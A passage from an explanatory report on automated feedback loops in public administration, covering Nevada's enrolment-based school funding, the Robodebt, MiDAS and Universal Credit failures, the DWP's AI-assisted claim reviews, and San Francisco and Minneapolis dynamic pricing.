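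Clark County's enrolment fell from a peak of about 327,000 in 2017 to roughly 278,000 in October 2026, according to Focal News' *Nevada Bill Would Lock School Funding to October Enrollment* (2026). The district blames falling birth rates and competition for pupils. After a 50 million dollar cut in the spring, it faced another of 51.6 million in the autumn. According to Sheehan's opinion article *CCSD Wants Nevada to Fix Its School Budget Surprises* (2026), schools would have had to cover 29.1 million of this and the central administration the rest.

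The trouble at Clark is that a school's costs don't fall as quickly as its income. A school of 600 that loses 20 pupils loses about 188,000 dollars, but if the 20 are spread among its two dozen classes, it still needs a teacher in every classroom. This differs from the oscillation that delayed corrections cause, because Clark's enrolment has been falling for years and the quarterly counts recorded the fall promptly. Up-to-date data make a controller more stable when it can act on them smoothly, but a school can mostly act only by cutting a post or merging classes mid-year.

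On 25 September 2026 Governor Joe Lombardo approved an emergency regulation to prevent the cuts. The regulation based 2026–27 funding on the enrolment figures the Legislature had already approved, according to *Lombardo approves emergency school funding regulation* (Nevada Governor's Office, 2026). Hernandez (2026) reported in *Lombardo approves emergency funding for districts struggling with enrollment dips* that the state's school superintendent described it as a way to gain time for a lasting solution.

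If the regulation expires with nothing in its place, funding will adjust to two years of falling enrolment at once. Medicare's postponed fee cuts grew similarly, though Nevada has so far overridden its formula for only one year.

### A safety net with a hole in it

Nevada already had a hold-harmless rule, which protects a district's funding when enrolment falls. If enrolment in a quarter is 95 per cent or less of the figure for the same quarter a year earlier, the state pays for the earlier number, according to *NRS 387.1223* on Public.Law.

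According to Sheehan, Clark had lost more than 10,400 pupils. That is about 3.6 per cent of its enrolment, too small a fall to qualify.

Near the rule's threshold, losing more pupils can leave a district with more funding. A district of 10,000 pupils loses about 4.6 million dollars a year in basic funding if its enrolment falls by 490, but none if it falls by 500. Engineers often give controllers a dead band, a range around the target in which small errors trigger no correction. Nevada's rule does the reverse, cutting funding in full for small falls in enrolment and not at all for large ones. This protects districts from the effects of a sudden large fall, but a district that steadily loses 3 or 4 per cent of its pupils a year is still exposed to a cut every autumn.

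Until 2015, Nevada compared enrolment on a single count day each year. The Nevada Legislature's *SB508* changed the test to average daily enrolment over a quarter. Legislators later recognised that a long decline in enrolment might need a different approach. FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes Title 34. Education § 387.121* records that they intended to soften the effects for certain districts, possibly by funding them on a three-year rolling average, but this statement of intent does not itself fund any district.

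### Senate Bill 89

The Clark County School District backs Senate Bill 89, which would return to an annual count by basing each year's funding on enrolment the previous October. The bill's sponsors filed it on 18 November 2026, and it is before the Senate Finance Committee. Legislators will take it up when their session opens in February 2027.

If the formula used last year's count, Clark would know its funding before it hired anyone. It could leave posts empty when teachers retire and plan closures over the summer, instead of moving teachers and pupils in October. This would not make the cuts smaller. Clark expects to lose another 45,000 pupils over five years, or about 9,000 a year, and at the fiscal 2025 base its funding would still fall by about 85 million dollars each year.

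The bill treats growing districts differently because a school that grows by 10 per cent a year would otherwise receive almost no money for one in eleven of its pupils. Focal News reports that such districts could use a higher figure based on their growth over the previous three school years. The state could therefore pay twice for some pupils. If a child moves from a Clark school to a growing charter school, Clark would still receive money for the place the child held last October, while the charter school's growth allowance would cover the child's new place.

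Using old enrolment counts also lets schools game the formula. A charter school with 600 pupils could drop a grade, teach 500 and collect money for 600. Under the bill, a school or district that deliberately reduces its enrolment to get disproportionate funding, for example by eliminating a grade or moving into smaller premises, would have to use the current October count. Existing law has a similar clause for the 95 per cent rule.

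Someone will have to judge intent, because honest and dishonest cases can look the same in the data. Clark is already considering closing schools because it has too few pupils to fill them. Moving into smaller buildings is a sensible response to falling enrolment, and giving districts time to do it is one of the best reasons for using last year's count. An automatic rule that treated every such move as gaming would punish the districts that adapt fastest.

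Texas funds its schools according to average daily attendance, and legislators from both parties have filed bills to use enrolment instead. According to Zeeble (2026), in *Some Texas lawmakers want to tie education funding to enrollment*, supporters consider enrolment fairer, while opponents want to keep the incentive to get children into class. Enrolment varies less from day to day than attendance does, but a school funded by enrolment loses no money when an enrolled pupil stops attending.

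### Who pays for stability

If Clark loses 9,000 pupils a year, basing its funding on the previous October's count would cost Nevada about 85 million dollars a year more than funding actual enrolment, because the state would be paying for pupils who had left. The extra cost would continue for as long as the decline did. An earlier version of the district's plan would have used the previous October's count or a three-year average, whichever was higher. In a steady decline, an average of the last three October counts would be about two years out of date, so the extra cost would double to about 170 million dollars a year.

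Sheehan objects that money should follow the child, and wants a time limit on any such protection. Nevada expects its education reserve to hold about $649 million at the end of the current two-year budget. Withdrawing $85 million a year would use that up in under eight years if nothing replenished it.

Without new money, the state would have to lower the base amount for every pupil. Covering 85 million dollars this way would lower it by about 175 dollars for each of Nevada's roughly 485,000 pupils, and growing districts would help pay for shrinking ones. Focal News reports that the bill would also remove the power of the governor and Legislature to reduce the per-pupil rate from one year to the next. Reserves, taxpayers or other public services would then have to cover the cost.

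England combines two of these devices. Most of its schools receive money based on the previous October's pupil count, so a child who leaves in November doesn't reduce that year's budget. A minimum funding guarantee also limits how far a school's funding per pupil can fall each year, which protects schools when the formula or their mix of pupils changes. A similar limit in Nevada would have reduced Washoe's loss of a third of its at-risk money.

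The English guarantee doesn't protect a school from losing money when its pupil numbers fall. Suppose a school receives 5,000 pounds per pupil and the guarantee rules out any fall in that amount. If the school goes from 400 pupils to 380, it still loses 100,000 pounds, but a year later than it would with an up-to-date count. Local authorities can help pay for the guarantee by capping the increases of schools that gain under the formula. A school whose pupils have become needier may therefore wait years for its full increase because some of that money is used to slow another school's losses.

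## What do automated welfare failures show about missing feedback?

When Nevada's funding formula hurt school districts, the governor overrode it early in the school year. People on benefits seldom have as much influence as school districts, so a mistake in a benefit rule can last far longer. Australia's debt recovery scheme Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment fraud system MiDAS and the monthly income calculation in Britain's Universal Credit all failed in ways that affected tens of thousands of people or more.

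These systems mostly applied fixed rules. None was an AI agent or changed its own parameters in response to results. Their histories show how long a wrong setting can persist when the feedback that should prompt a correction is slow, weak or ignored.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but Robodebt used tax office figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps. The system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove they had not under-reported their earnings. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

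Suppose a casual warehouse worker earns 1,600 dollars a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. From January to June she has no work, correctly reports earning nothing, and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above 100. An automated system averages her annual income of 20,800 dollars over the tax year and treats her as having earned 800 dollars every fortnight. On that income she would have qualified for only 150 dollars, so the system calculates an overpayment of 350 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit. It bills her for 4,550 dollars, although she owes nothing.

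The calculation works only for people with steady earnings, and few people on benefits have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government records for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he reported that among recipients with earnings, less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. More than 80 per cent of those with variable incomes at times earned at least 200 dollars a fortnight more or less than their average.

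Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show that they had not earned the money in a particular fortnight, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010, and the agency did not have to show that they had. Some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and the system treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a debt.

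The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at 1.763 billion Australian dollars or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. That averages about 4,100 dollars each. The government recovered about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their current benefits and seizing their tax refunds.

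### Warnings that did not change the rule

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

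Appeals produced the next warnings. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister told parliament that rulings questioning averaging began in 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. These hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

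Each ruling settled one person's case, and the agency went on applying the same calculation to everyone else. The government could have challenged the rulings in court, which would have settled the law for all claimants, but it didn't. The official in charge of the agency's internal reviews admitted she had never read one of the key 2017 rulings, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported.

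An outside investigation then wrongly cleared the scheme. After public criticism, the agency paused Robodebt in January 2017 while it made improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law, and the agency resumed it. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Without the Ombudsman's conclusion, the government would have found it harder to justify restarting the scheme.

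The threat of a court ruling finally stopped Robodebt. Deanna Amato, who had worked full time for half a tax year and claimed a student payment for the other half, brought a test case in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The scheme ended in November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

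Little of that delay came from the tribunal. In 2023–24, the median appeal against the agency that now runs these payments took 16 weeks, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). If appeals took about as long in 2017, information that averaging was unlawful reached the agency quickly but had no effect for more than two years. The royal commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions, spotting legal principles in them or bringing important ones to senior staff.

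The amount of money recovered was also a misleading measure of success. The government expected the wider package of measures to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and it judged the scheme by the money recovered. A false debt that somebody paid added as much to that total as a genuine one, so errors made the scheme look more successful. A controller that adjusted the rule to increase the total would have made the rule harsher.

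The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended several ways to repair this feedback. Frontline staff should have an open way to report problems, and managers should have a process for responding. Departments should tell their most senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and the tribunal should publish those decisions. Independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and an official body should have the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

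Similar problems continued in 2024. In August, the tribunal cast doubt on income apportionment, another method the Department of Social Services used to recalculate debts. In October, the department said it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law rather than the tribunal's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined four other agencies that year and found that none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions.

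Compensation has been slower still. A first settlement in 2021 paid 112 million dollars. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another worth up to 548.5 million, including 475 million in compensation. Documents released by the royal commission had supported a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly broke the law. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the whole package was supposed to save. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, depending on their category, or have their losses assessed individually. Services Australia expects payments for individual assessments to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

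### MiDAS and the missing check

Michigan's MiDAS system went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. Bridge Michigan reported that the system was designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

Many of the false findings came from averaging, this time over three months. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $462 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later barred Michigan from using averages in this way.

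The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a state review published in December 2016, which covered only part of the 53,633 cases. The review found that, in cases the computer had decided, 93 per cent of fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017), so the figure isn't an error rate for every fraud finding the agency made in those years.

A second review covered 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of the overturned cases, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers were slow to do. Some of these claimants may therefore have been overpaid, but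 the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence to prove it.

Michigan's accounts could have prompted an earlier check of its fraud detection. A state fund that collects penalties and interest, including from people accused of fraud, grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Such an increase might mean that fraud had risen sharply, detection had greatly improved, or the detector was wrong. Rechecking a few hundred random cases by hand would have narrowed down the cause within weeks. Instead, the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. By then the state had repaid $5.4 million to people wrongly found guilty.

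Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Trained staff then investigated each case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. In 2017 the state agreed to broad reforms. Claimants also sued for damages in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek compensation for violations of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed that autumn, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

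### Steady wages and a swinging benefit

Timing errors in Universal Credit, the British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, made payments oscillate even when claimants' circumstances had not changed. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four working mothers with this problem.

Universal Credit counts the wages a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month she first claimed. Suppose her period starts on the last day of each month, which is also her payday. If that day falls on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer pays her a day or two early. Two salaries then fall in one period and none in the next.

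In 2018, a parent who received help with housing costs could earn 192 pounds a month before the benefit started to fall. This is the work allowance. Every pound above it reduced the award by 63 pence. If the claimant earns 800 pounds a month and her maximum award is 1,000, one salary in a period gives her

$$1000 - 0.63 \times (800 - 192) = 617$$

The award falls to 113 pounds when the period includes two salaries and rises to 1,000 when it includes none. It arrives about a week after the period ends. Given the actual weekends and holidays of 2018, her income in pounds is as follows.

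| Calendar month | Salary | Universal Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| March | 800 | 617 | 1,417 |
| April | 800 | 113 | 913 |
| May | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| June | 800 | 617 | 1,417 |
| July | 800 | 113 | 913 |

The labour inspectorate's breach rate oscillated because the corrections were too strong and relied on old data. Here, the swings occur because the system measures a monthly salary over months that don't line up with the pay periods. A weaker correction would make the swings smaller, but only assigning each salary to the right period would remove them.

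The swings don't cancel out, because the work allowance goes unused in a period without wages. This costs the claimant 121 pounds each time, and it happened four times in 2018, for a total loss of 484 pounds. Danielle Johnson, one of the four mothers, estimated her own loss at about 500 pounds a year.

Claire Woods, another of them, received 65 pounds for a period with two salary payments and 1,281 pounds for one with none. She was reluctant to accept a promotion because two of the higher payments in one period would have reduced her award to zero. The benefit was meant to encourage work, but it was making it easier to budget without a job. Erin Barrett fell about 1,800 pounds behind with her rent.

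The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defended the calculation. It argued that awards should respond quickly to changes in income, that millions of automatic calculations a month need clear inputs, and that automation saves administrative costs, leaving more money for benefits. Changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half, and perhaps 85,000 claimants had the problem. If each needed four corrections a year, the work would take 510,000 hours annually, or roughly 300 full-time staff.

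The judges accepted part of this argument. A lower court had read the regulations as allowing officials to assign wages to the month in which people earned them. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, partly because the regulations had to work for an automatic system. But officials could predict the double paydays years in advance, and the court didn't believe that programmers couldn't make the software recognise them. On 22 June 2020 it ruled that the department's refusal to solve the problem was irrational, a finding that English courts rarely make. If 85,000 claimants each lost 484 pounds a year, they lost 41 million pounds a year in total, several times the department's lowest estimate of the repair cost.

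The government laid new regulations before Parliament that October, and they took effect on 16 November. The department can now assign two monthly salaries to different periods if this is more accurate, as Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*. When an MP asked about compensation for past losses, the department replied that the remedy would apply in future, according to StreetGuide's *Universal Credit* (2020). But an appeal could reopen past awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four awards from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to decide them again.

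### Where correction should have entered

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Yearly income → average → letter → debt → reported savings | Quarterly wages → average → fraud finding → penalty income | Payroll report → monthly income → award |
| Where correction should have entered | Legal and staff warnings, tribunal rulings, the Ombudsman | A staff check before each finding, random audits | Claimants' complaints, a software check for double paydays |
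| What changed the rule | Legal advice and a court case | The agency ended automatic findings | A Court of Appeal ruling |
| Time in force | 4 years 4 months | Under 2 years | Over 7 years |

The Universal Credit rule lasted longest, although its harm was the easiest to see in a bank statement. The Court of Appeal found no sign that officials had told ministers about the problem during the benefit's design. Officials had discussed programming the computer to flag sudden changes in earnings, but the final system had no such flag. The rule changed 31 months after the mothers' first legal claims in April 2018, almost exactly as long as Robodebt lasted after Carney's first ruling.

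In all three cases, the institution could keep the rule running with little harm to itself while the errors harmed other people. A school district that loses money has accountants and a lobbyist to help it object, but a claimant with a false debt often can only wait in a phone queue, and may not know that thousands of other people have received the same letter.

### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

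The number of appeals an agency receives depends on both how many errors it makes and how likely the people affected are to appeal, so an agency with a low appeal rate may wrongly conclude that its decisions are mostly right. Suppose two agencies each issue 100,000 debts and receive 800 appeals. At the first, 10 per cent of the debts are wrong, and 8 per cent of the people with wrong debts appeal. At the second, 80 per cent are wrong, but the letters are so confusing that only 1 per cent of the people with wrong debts appeal.

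People may not appeal because they trust the government's arithmetic, lack old payslips or decide that a small debt isn't worth months of worry. Those most likely to suffer from a decision, such as people who are ill or in crisis, are also among the least likely to challenge it. If an agency makes its forms harder to complete, appeals will fall while errors stay the same or rise.

The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, but it is also biased, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A random audit of all decisions avoids both problems. In a sample of 200 debts, the first agency would find about 20 errors and the second about 160, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

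Appeals are better at revealing that the rule itself is unlawful. If a tribunal decides that averaging is unlawful, its reasoning applies to every debt that depends on averaging. Carney's five rulings were a tiny fraction of the 433,000 cases, and an AI agent that weighed appeals only by number would have ignored them. An agent that adjusts a benefit parameter therefore needs a person to read the reasons for successful appeals, and a requirement to pause adjustments when those reasons cast doubt on whether the rule is lawful.

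### The systems of 2026

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP is testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review, and that the DWP says staff will make all the decisions. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews check claims at risk of being wrong, which can mean an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. In effect, the model helps set an inspection rate for different kinds of claimant.

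The department has a reasonable case for checking more claims. *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), its written answer from October, puts fraud at 2.2 per cent, down from a peak of 3.0 per cent in the year to March 2022. The department has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, and is paying for up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff. A model that selects claims well would let those staff find more errors with fewer intrusive reviews, and could also find people who are receiving too little.

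The answer also said that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is consistent with the test, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But the MP had asked what share of AI referrals proved justified and how results differed between groups such as disabled people or ethnic minorities, and the answer gave no such figures. Without the same measurements for the model that selects claims for review, nobody outside the department can tell whether it finds errors or mainly sends certain groups through more checks.

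Even a good model will select many people whose claims are correct. Suppose random reviews find an error in 10 per cent of claims, and reviews selected by the model find one in 20 per cent. In 100,000 reviews, the model would find 20,000 errors, but 80,000 people with correct claims would also have to send in documents. In December 2026 a disabled woman said that the department had destroyed her life by reviewing her claim repeatedly, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts (Disability News Service, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). One account cannot show how common this is, but the department could find out by counting how many people it reviews more than once without finding an error.

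Each review record also has to distinguish proven errors from cases where the claimant didn't reply. If the department stops the payment in such a case, it may look like a saving. A model trained on such records would learn to select people who struggle to answer letters, and so repeat Robodebt's mistake at an earlier stage. Staff can prevent this only if they look beyond the software's suggestion and record why a payment stopped. Random reviews would provide a comparison group, as random visits did for the labour inspectorate.

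American states are introducing AI into benefit systems too. Al Bayan's *أكسيوس* (2026), an Arabic summary of reporting by the news site Axios, describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Florida's legislators included an AI system for checking food assistance eligibility in the 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify unemployment applications. States face stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and hope software can take over some of the work.

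A wrong answer from a chatbot can mislead an applicant, while an error by an eligibility checker can stop their food assistance. Policy analysts warn that an automated checker could exclude eligible households over small differences between the incomes they report on separate forms. SNAP's payment error rate does not count wrongful refusals, so Florida would have to recheck a random sample of refused applications to detect them.

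Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, and it cut the hours of thousands of residents until a lawsuit succeeded. It emerged during the case that officials had not forecast how large the cuts would be, and that nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Without a forecast, officials had nothing to compare the first month's results with, so they had no early sign that the cuts were a mistake.

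## What does dynamic pricing show about fast loops?

Automated pricing gives its operators early feedback, which benefit systems often lack. A city that raises a parking charge can count the parked cars the same week, while a false debt notice may take years to reach a court. Prices also change often, and computers record both the prices and the responses, so pricing is the best-documented kind of feedback loop. Most of the controllers described here are fixed formulas, and AI agents appear only in a laboratory market.

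### San Francisco's parking prices

Drivers who can't find a street space circle the block, which adds traffic and holds up buses. In 2011 San Francisco began a trial called SFpark, which adjusted parking prices to keep a space or two free on every block. Sensors in the road measured how full each block was. About every eight weeks, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) compared average occupancy with a target of 60 to 80 per cent and changed the hourly price by a fixed step, according to its *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation* (2014).

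| Average occupancy | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | +25 cents |
| 60% to below 80% | None |
| 30% to below 60% | −25 cents |
| Below 30% | −50 cents |

Each block had separate prices for morning, midday and afternoon, and for weekdays and weekends. No price could go below 25 cents or above 6 dollars.

The target range acts as a dead band, and the fixed steps as a step cap. The long interval gave drivers time to notice a new price and the agency time to measure its effect before the next change. *Getting the Prices Right* (Pierce and Shoup, 2013) reports that the agency also published occupancy and price data before each change.

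SFMTA's *SFpark Pricing Policy* (2012) required at least seven days' public notice of price changes at the city's garages and used a formula that allowed for the seasons. Suppose a garage is 63 per cent full in spring, up from 52 per cent the spring before, and was 46 per cent full last summer. The formula adds the 11-point rise to last summer's figure and forecasts 57 per cent for the coming summer. The price stays the same because that forecast is within the garages' dead band of 40 to 80 per cent. A formula that used only the latest quarter would base the summer price on spring occupancy.

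Pierce and Shoup examined more than 5,000 changes in street parking prices and found an average elasticity of −0.4, meaning that a 10 per cent higher price went with 4 per cent lower occupancy. On a block that charges 3 dollars and is 90 per cent full, a 25-cent increase would lower occupancy by about 3 percentage points. The dead band is 20 points wide, so a typical step can't move a block from too full to too empty.

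The margin is smaller at low prices. Going from 25 to 50 cents doubles the price, and if the same elasticity holds over such a large change, occupancy falls from 82 to 62 per cent. On a block with more price-sensitive drivers, occupancy would fall below 60 per cent, and the formula would cut the price back to 25 cents.

The elasticity estimate is uncertain because occupancy determined the price changes. *Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?* (Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire, 2014) criticises the estimate for not accounting for this. Suppose a block is usually 78 per cent full but happens to average 82 per cent for a few weeks. The price goes up, occupancy returns to 78 per cent as it would have anyway, and the price increase appears to have worked. An AI agent that learned from its own adjustments could make the same mistake and overestimate its influence.

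### Did the parking trial work?

SFMTA compared seven pilot districts with two control areas, where the price stayed at 2 dollars. The figures below are shares of weekday metered time in spring 2011, before the first price change, and in spring 2013, around the time of the tenth. "Too full" means at least 90 per cent occupied.

| | On target, before | On target, after | Too full, before | Too full, after |
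|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot areas | 33% | 43% | 17% | 14% |
| Control areas | 42% | 44% | 8% | 12% |
| Pilot blocks where most drivers paid | 32% | 64% | 14% | 8% |

The pilot areas gained eight points more than the control areas on the main measure, while their average price fell from 2.69 to 2.58 dollars. But the pilot areas had started further behind, and after two years they met the target about as often as areas where nobody had changed the price. The comparison is imperfect because no control area resembled the city centre and San Francisco was recovering from a recession.

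The improvement came late. Fifteen months into the trial, after the eighth price change, pilot blocks were too full 19 per cent of the time, slightly more than at the start. Someone who looked only at those blocks might have abandoned the scheme. In the control areas, the equivalent figure had risen from 8 to 20 per cent, so the prices may have been holding back a citywide rise in demand.

The last row of the table covers only 14 blocks, where drivers paid for at least 85 per cent of the time they parked. On other blocks, more drivers parked without paying, some illegally and some with disabled permits, and meter prices have little influence on such drivers.

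Millard-Ball and colleagues used statistical models to separate the trial's effects from citywide trends. They estimated that each price change brought a block only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points closer to the target range, or one to two points after ten changes. Their simulations suggest that SFpark cut the distance drivers circled by more than half, though the average driver in these simulations circled only 0.13 of a block. When the researchers left out the central and tourist districts, which had no good match among the control areas, the estimated effect on occupancy fell to about a quarter of its original size.

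Prices only rose in 37 per cent of the combinations of block and time period, only fell in another 37 per cent, and never changed in 5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent they both rose and fell. Some of these reversals could be overshooting, but seasons and new shops would also cause them.

By the tenth price change, about 16 per cent of metered hours cost 25 cents, the lower limit, according to SFMTA's figures. If blocks were still too empty at that price, the controller could not lower it further.

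### Average occupancy and a free space

In *Market-Priced Parking in Theory and Practice*, Manville and Chatman (2016) used paid street observers to record 13,431 parking sessions on about 40 priced block sides and nine control ones, in three rounds over one year. When the price rose, average occupancy fell, as the designers intended. But price changes had no effect on the share of minutes in which at least one space was free.

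Both results can be true. If a block with ten spaces is full for two hours and empty for a third, its average occupancy over the three hours is 67 per cent and the price stays the same. The average would be about the same if three spaces were free throughout. Drivers have to circle during the full hours in the first case, even though the controller has met its target. A longer averaging period hides more of these full hours.

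This is a form of metric drift that can happen without anyone manipulating the metric. The sensors could have supplied a better measure, such as the share of time a block was full. Millard-Ball and colleagues found that circling increased sharply only above 90 per cent occupancy, and that 43 blocks accounted for half of the hours above 96 per cent. Basing price changes on those hours would have concentrated them where drivers had trouble parking.

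The small steps that kept SFpark from overshooting also made it slow. A block priced 1 dollar too low needed four increases, which took about eight months, and a block that needed a price of 6.50 dollars could never reach it. Manville and Chatman don't blame the designers, because larger or more frequent changes might keep a space free more reliably, but drivers who found that their usual price had doubled might circle looking for a cheaper space. They describe a conflict between making prices effective, keeping them steady and getting the public to accept them.

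### People still move the limits

San Francisco extended the scheme to the whole city in 2018. At the last price adjustment in the pilot areas before then, 81 per cent of meters needed no change, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Adopts Demand-Responsive Pricing Program to Make Parking Easier*. A stable controller should produce this result, although it is easier to achieve with a wide dead band, the range within which the controller leaves prices alone.

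The SFMTA rules in the city's Transportation Code are a working example of an approved range. They fix the lowest and highest price, the 25-cent step and the occupancy levels that trigger it, and allow at most one change every 28 days. In practice, the agency adjusts prices about once a quarter. SFMTA's *On-Street Parking Pricing Policies* (2021) says that more dynamic pricing would be possible, but that the current approach keeps prices easy to understand.

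SFMTA now estimates parking occupancy from meter payments, according to its *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*. This removes the need for a sensor in every space, but it misses drivers who don't pay. Unless the estimate corrects for them, a full street where half the drivers haven't paid looks half empty, and the formula lowers a price that should go up.

In April 2025 the agency's board overrode the formula, raising the minimum price from 50 cents to 1 dollar and adding 25 cents to every meter. The board argued that the formula and its low minimum had ignored inflation, and said the increases were meant to catch up with rising costs (SFMTA, *Resolution No. 250415-034*, 2025). Pierce and Shoup had praised SFpark because the city could no longer justify higher prices by wanting more revenue.

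The formula kept running after the override, so some of the increase may not last. If the extra 25 cents pushes a block below 60 per cent occupancy, the next adjustment removes it, unless the price is already at the new minimum. On a block that stays within the dead band, the increase remains. Officials who override a controller need to decide whether it should be allowed to reverse their change.

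### A toll that changes every three minutes

On two motorways in Minneapolis, people driving alone can pay to use a faster lane, which is free for buses and shared cars. Every three minutes, software sets the toll between 25 cents and 8 dollars based on the number of vehicles per mile in that lane. The designers assumed that a higher toll would keep drivers out when the lane filled up.

Janson and Levinson, in *HOT or Not*, found the opposite. In two years of records, use of the lane typically rose just after the toll did. Their statistically significant estimates of elasticity ranged from about +0.03 to +0.85. Janson and Levinson think that drivers, who saw the toll but no journey times, took a high toll as a sign of congestion ahead. If so, many overestimated the benefit. Drivers saved an average of 0.8 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the road and time of day, and paid the equivalent of $61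 to $124 per hour saved. Some were probably also paying for a more predictable journey.

The records alone can't establish the cause, because the toll and the traffic both rise as rush hour builds. Janson and Levinson therefore changed the toll schedule three times without telling drivers. In the third and clearest experiment, in the winter of 2012–13, the morning toll was 39 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the lane held 8 per cent more vehicles per mile. After allowing for changes in the weeks before the experiment, the increases were 41 and 14 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.34.

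This evidence is still inconclusive. The new schedule should have raised the toll by only about 15 per cent, so much of the increase probably came from heavier use of the lane. Anything else that brought more cars that winter would have raised both numbers. The other two experiments gave less consistent results, and nobody asked the drivers how they interpreted the toll.

If the estimate is right, raising the toll draws more vehicles into the lane when it is meant to keep them out. Suppose the toll is 2.50 dollars and the lane holds 32 vehicles per mile. One more vehicle per mile raises the toll by 25 cents, or 10 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.34, that increase attracts about one more vehicle per mile, which raises the toll again. The toll stops rising at 3.50 dollars, the most the schedule allows until the lane holds 43 vehicles per mile. Without that limit, adjusting the toll faster would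 only make the error grow faster. Showing drivers the expected journey time in each lane would address the cause, because they would no longer have to guess it from the price.

Singapore adjusts its road charges much more slowly. Its Land Transport Authority reviews them every quarter and for the June and December school holidays, and publishes the new charges in advance. It aims for traffic speeds of 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on main roads. It raises the charge for a place and time of day if traffic is slower than that, and lowers it if traffic is faster. Drivers know the charge before they leave home, so they can change their route or departure time. Because the charge is set in advance, it is less likely to act as a signal about that day's traffic, but it also can't respond to an accident that morning.

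### A fee that changes without approval

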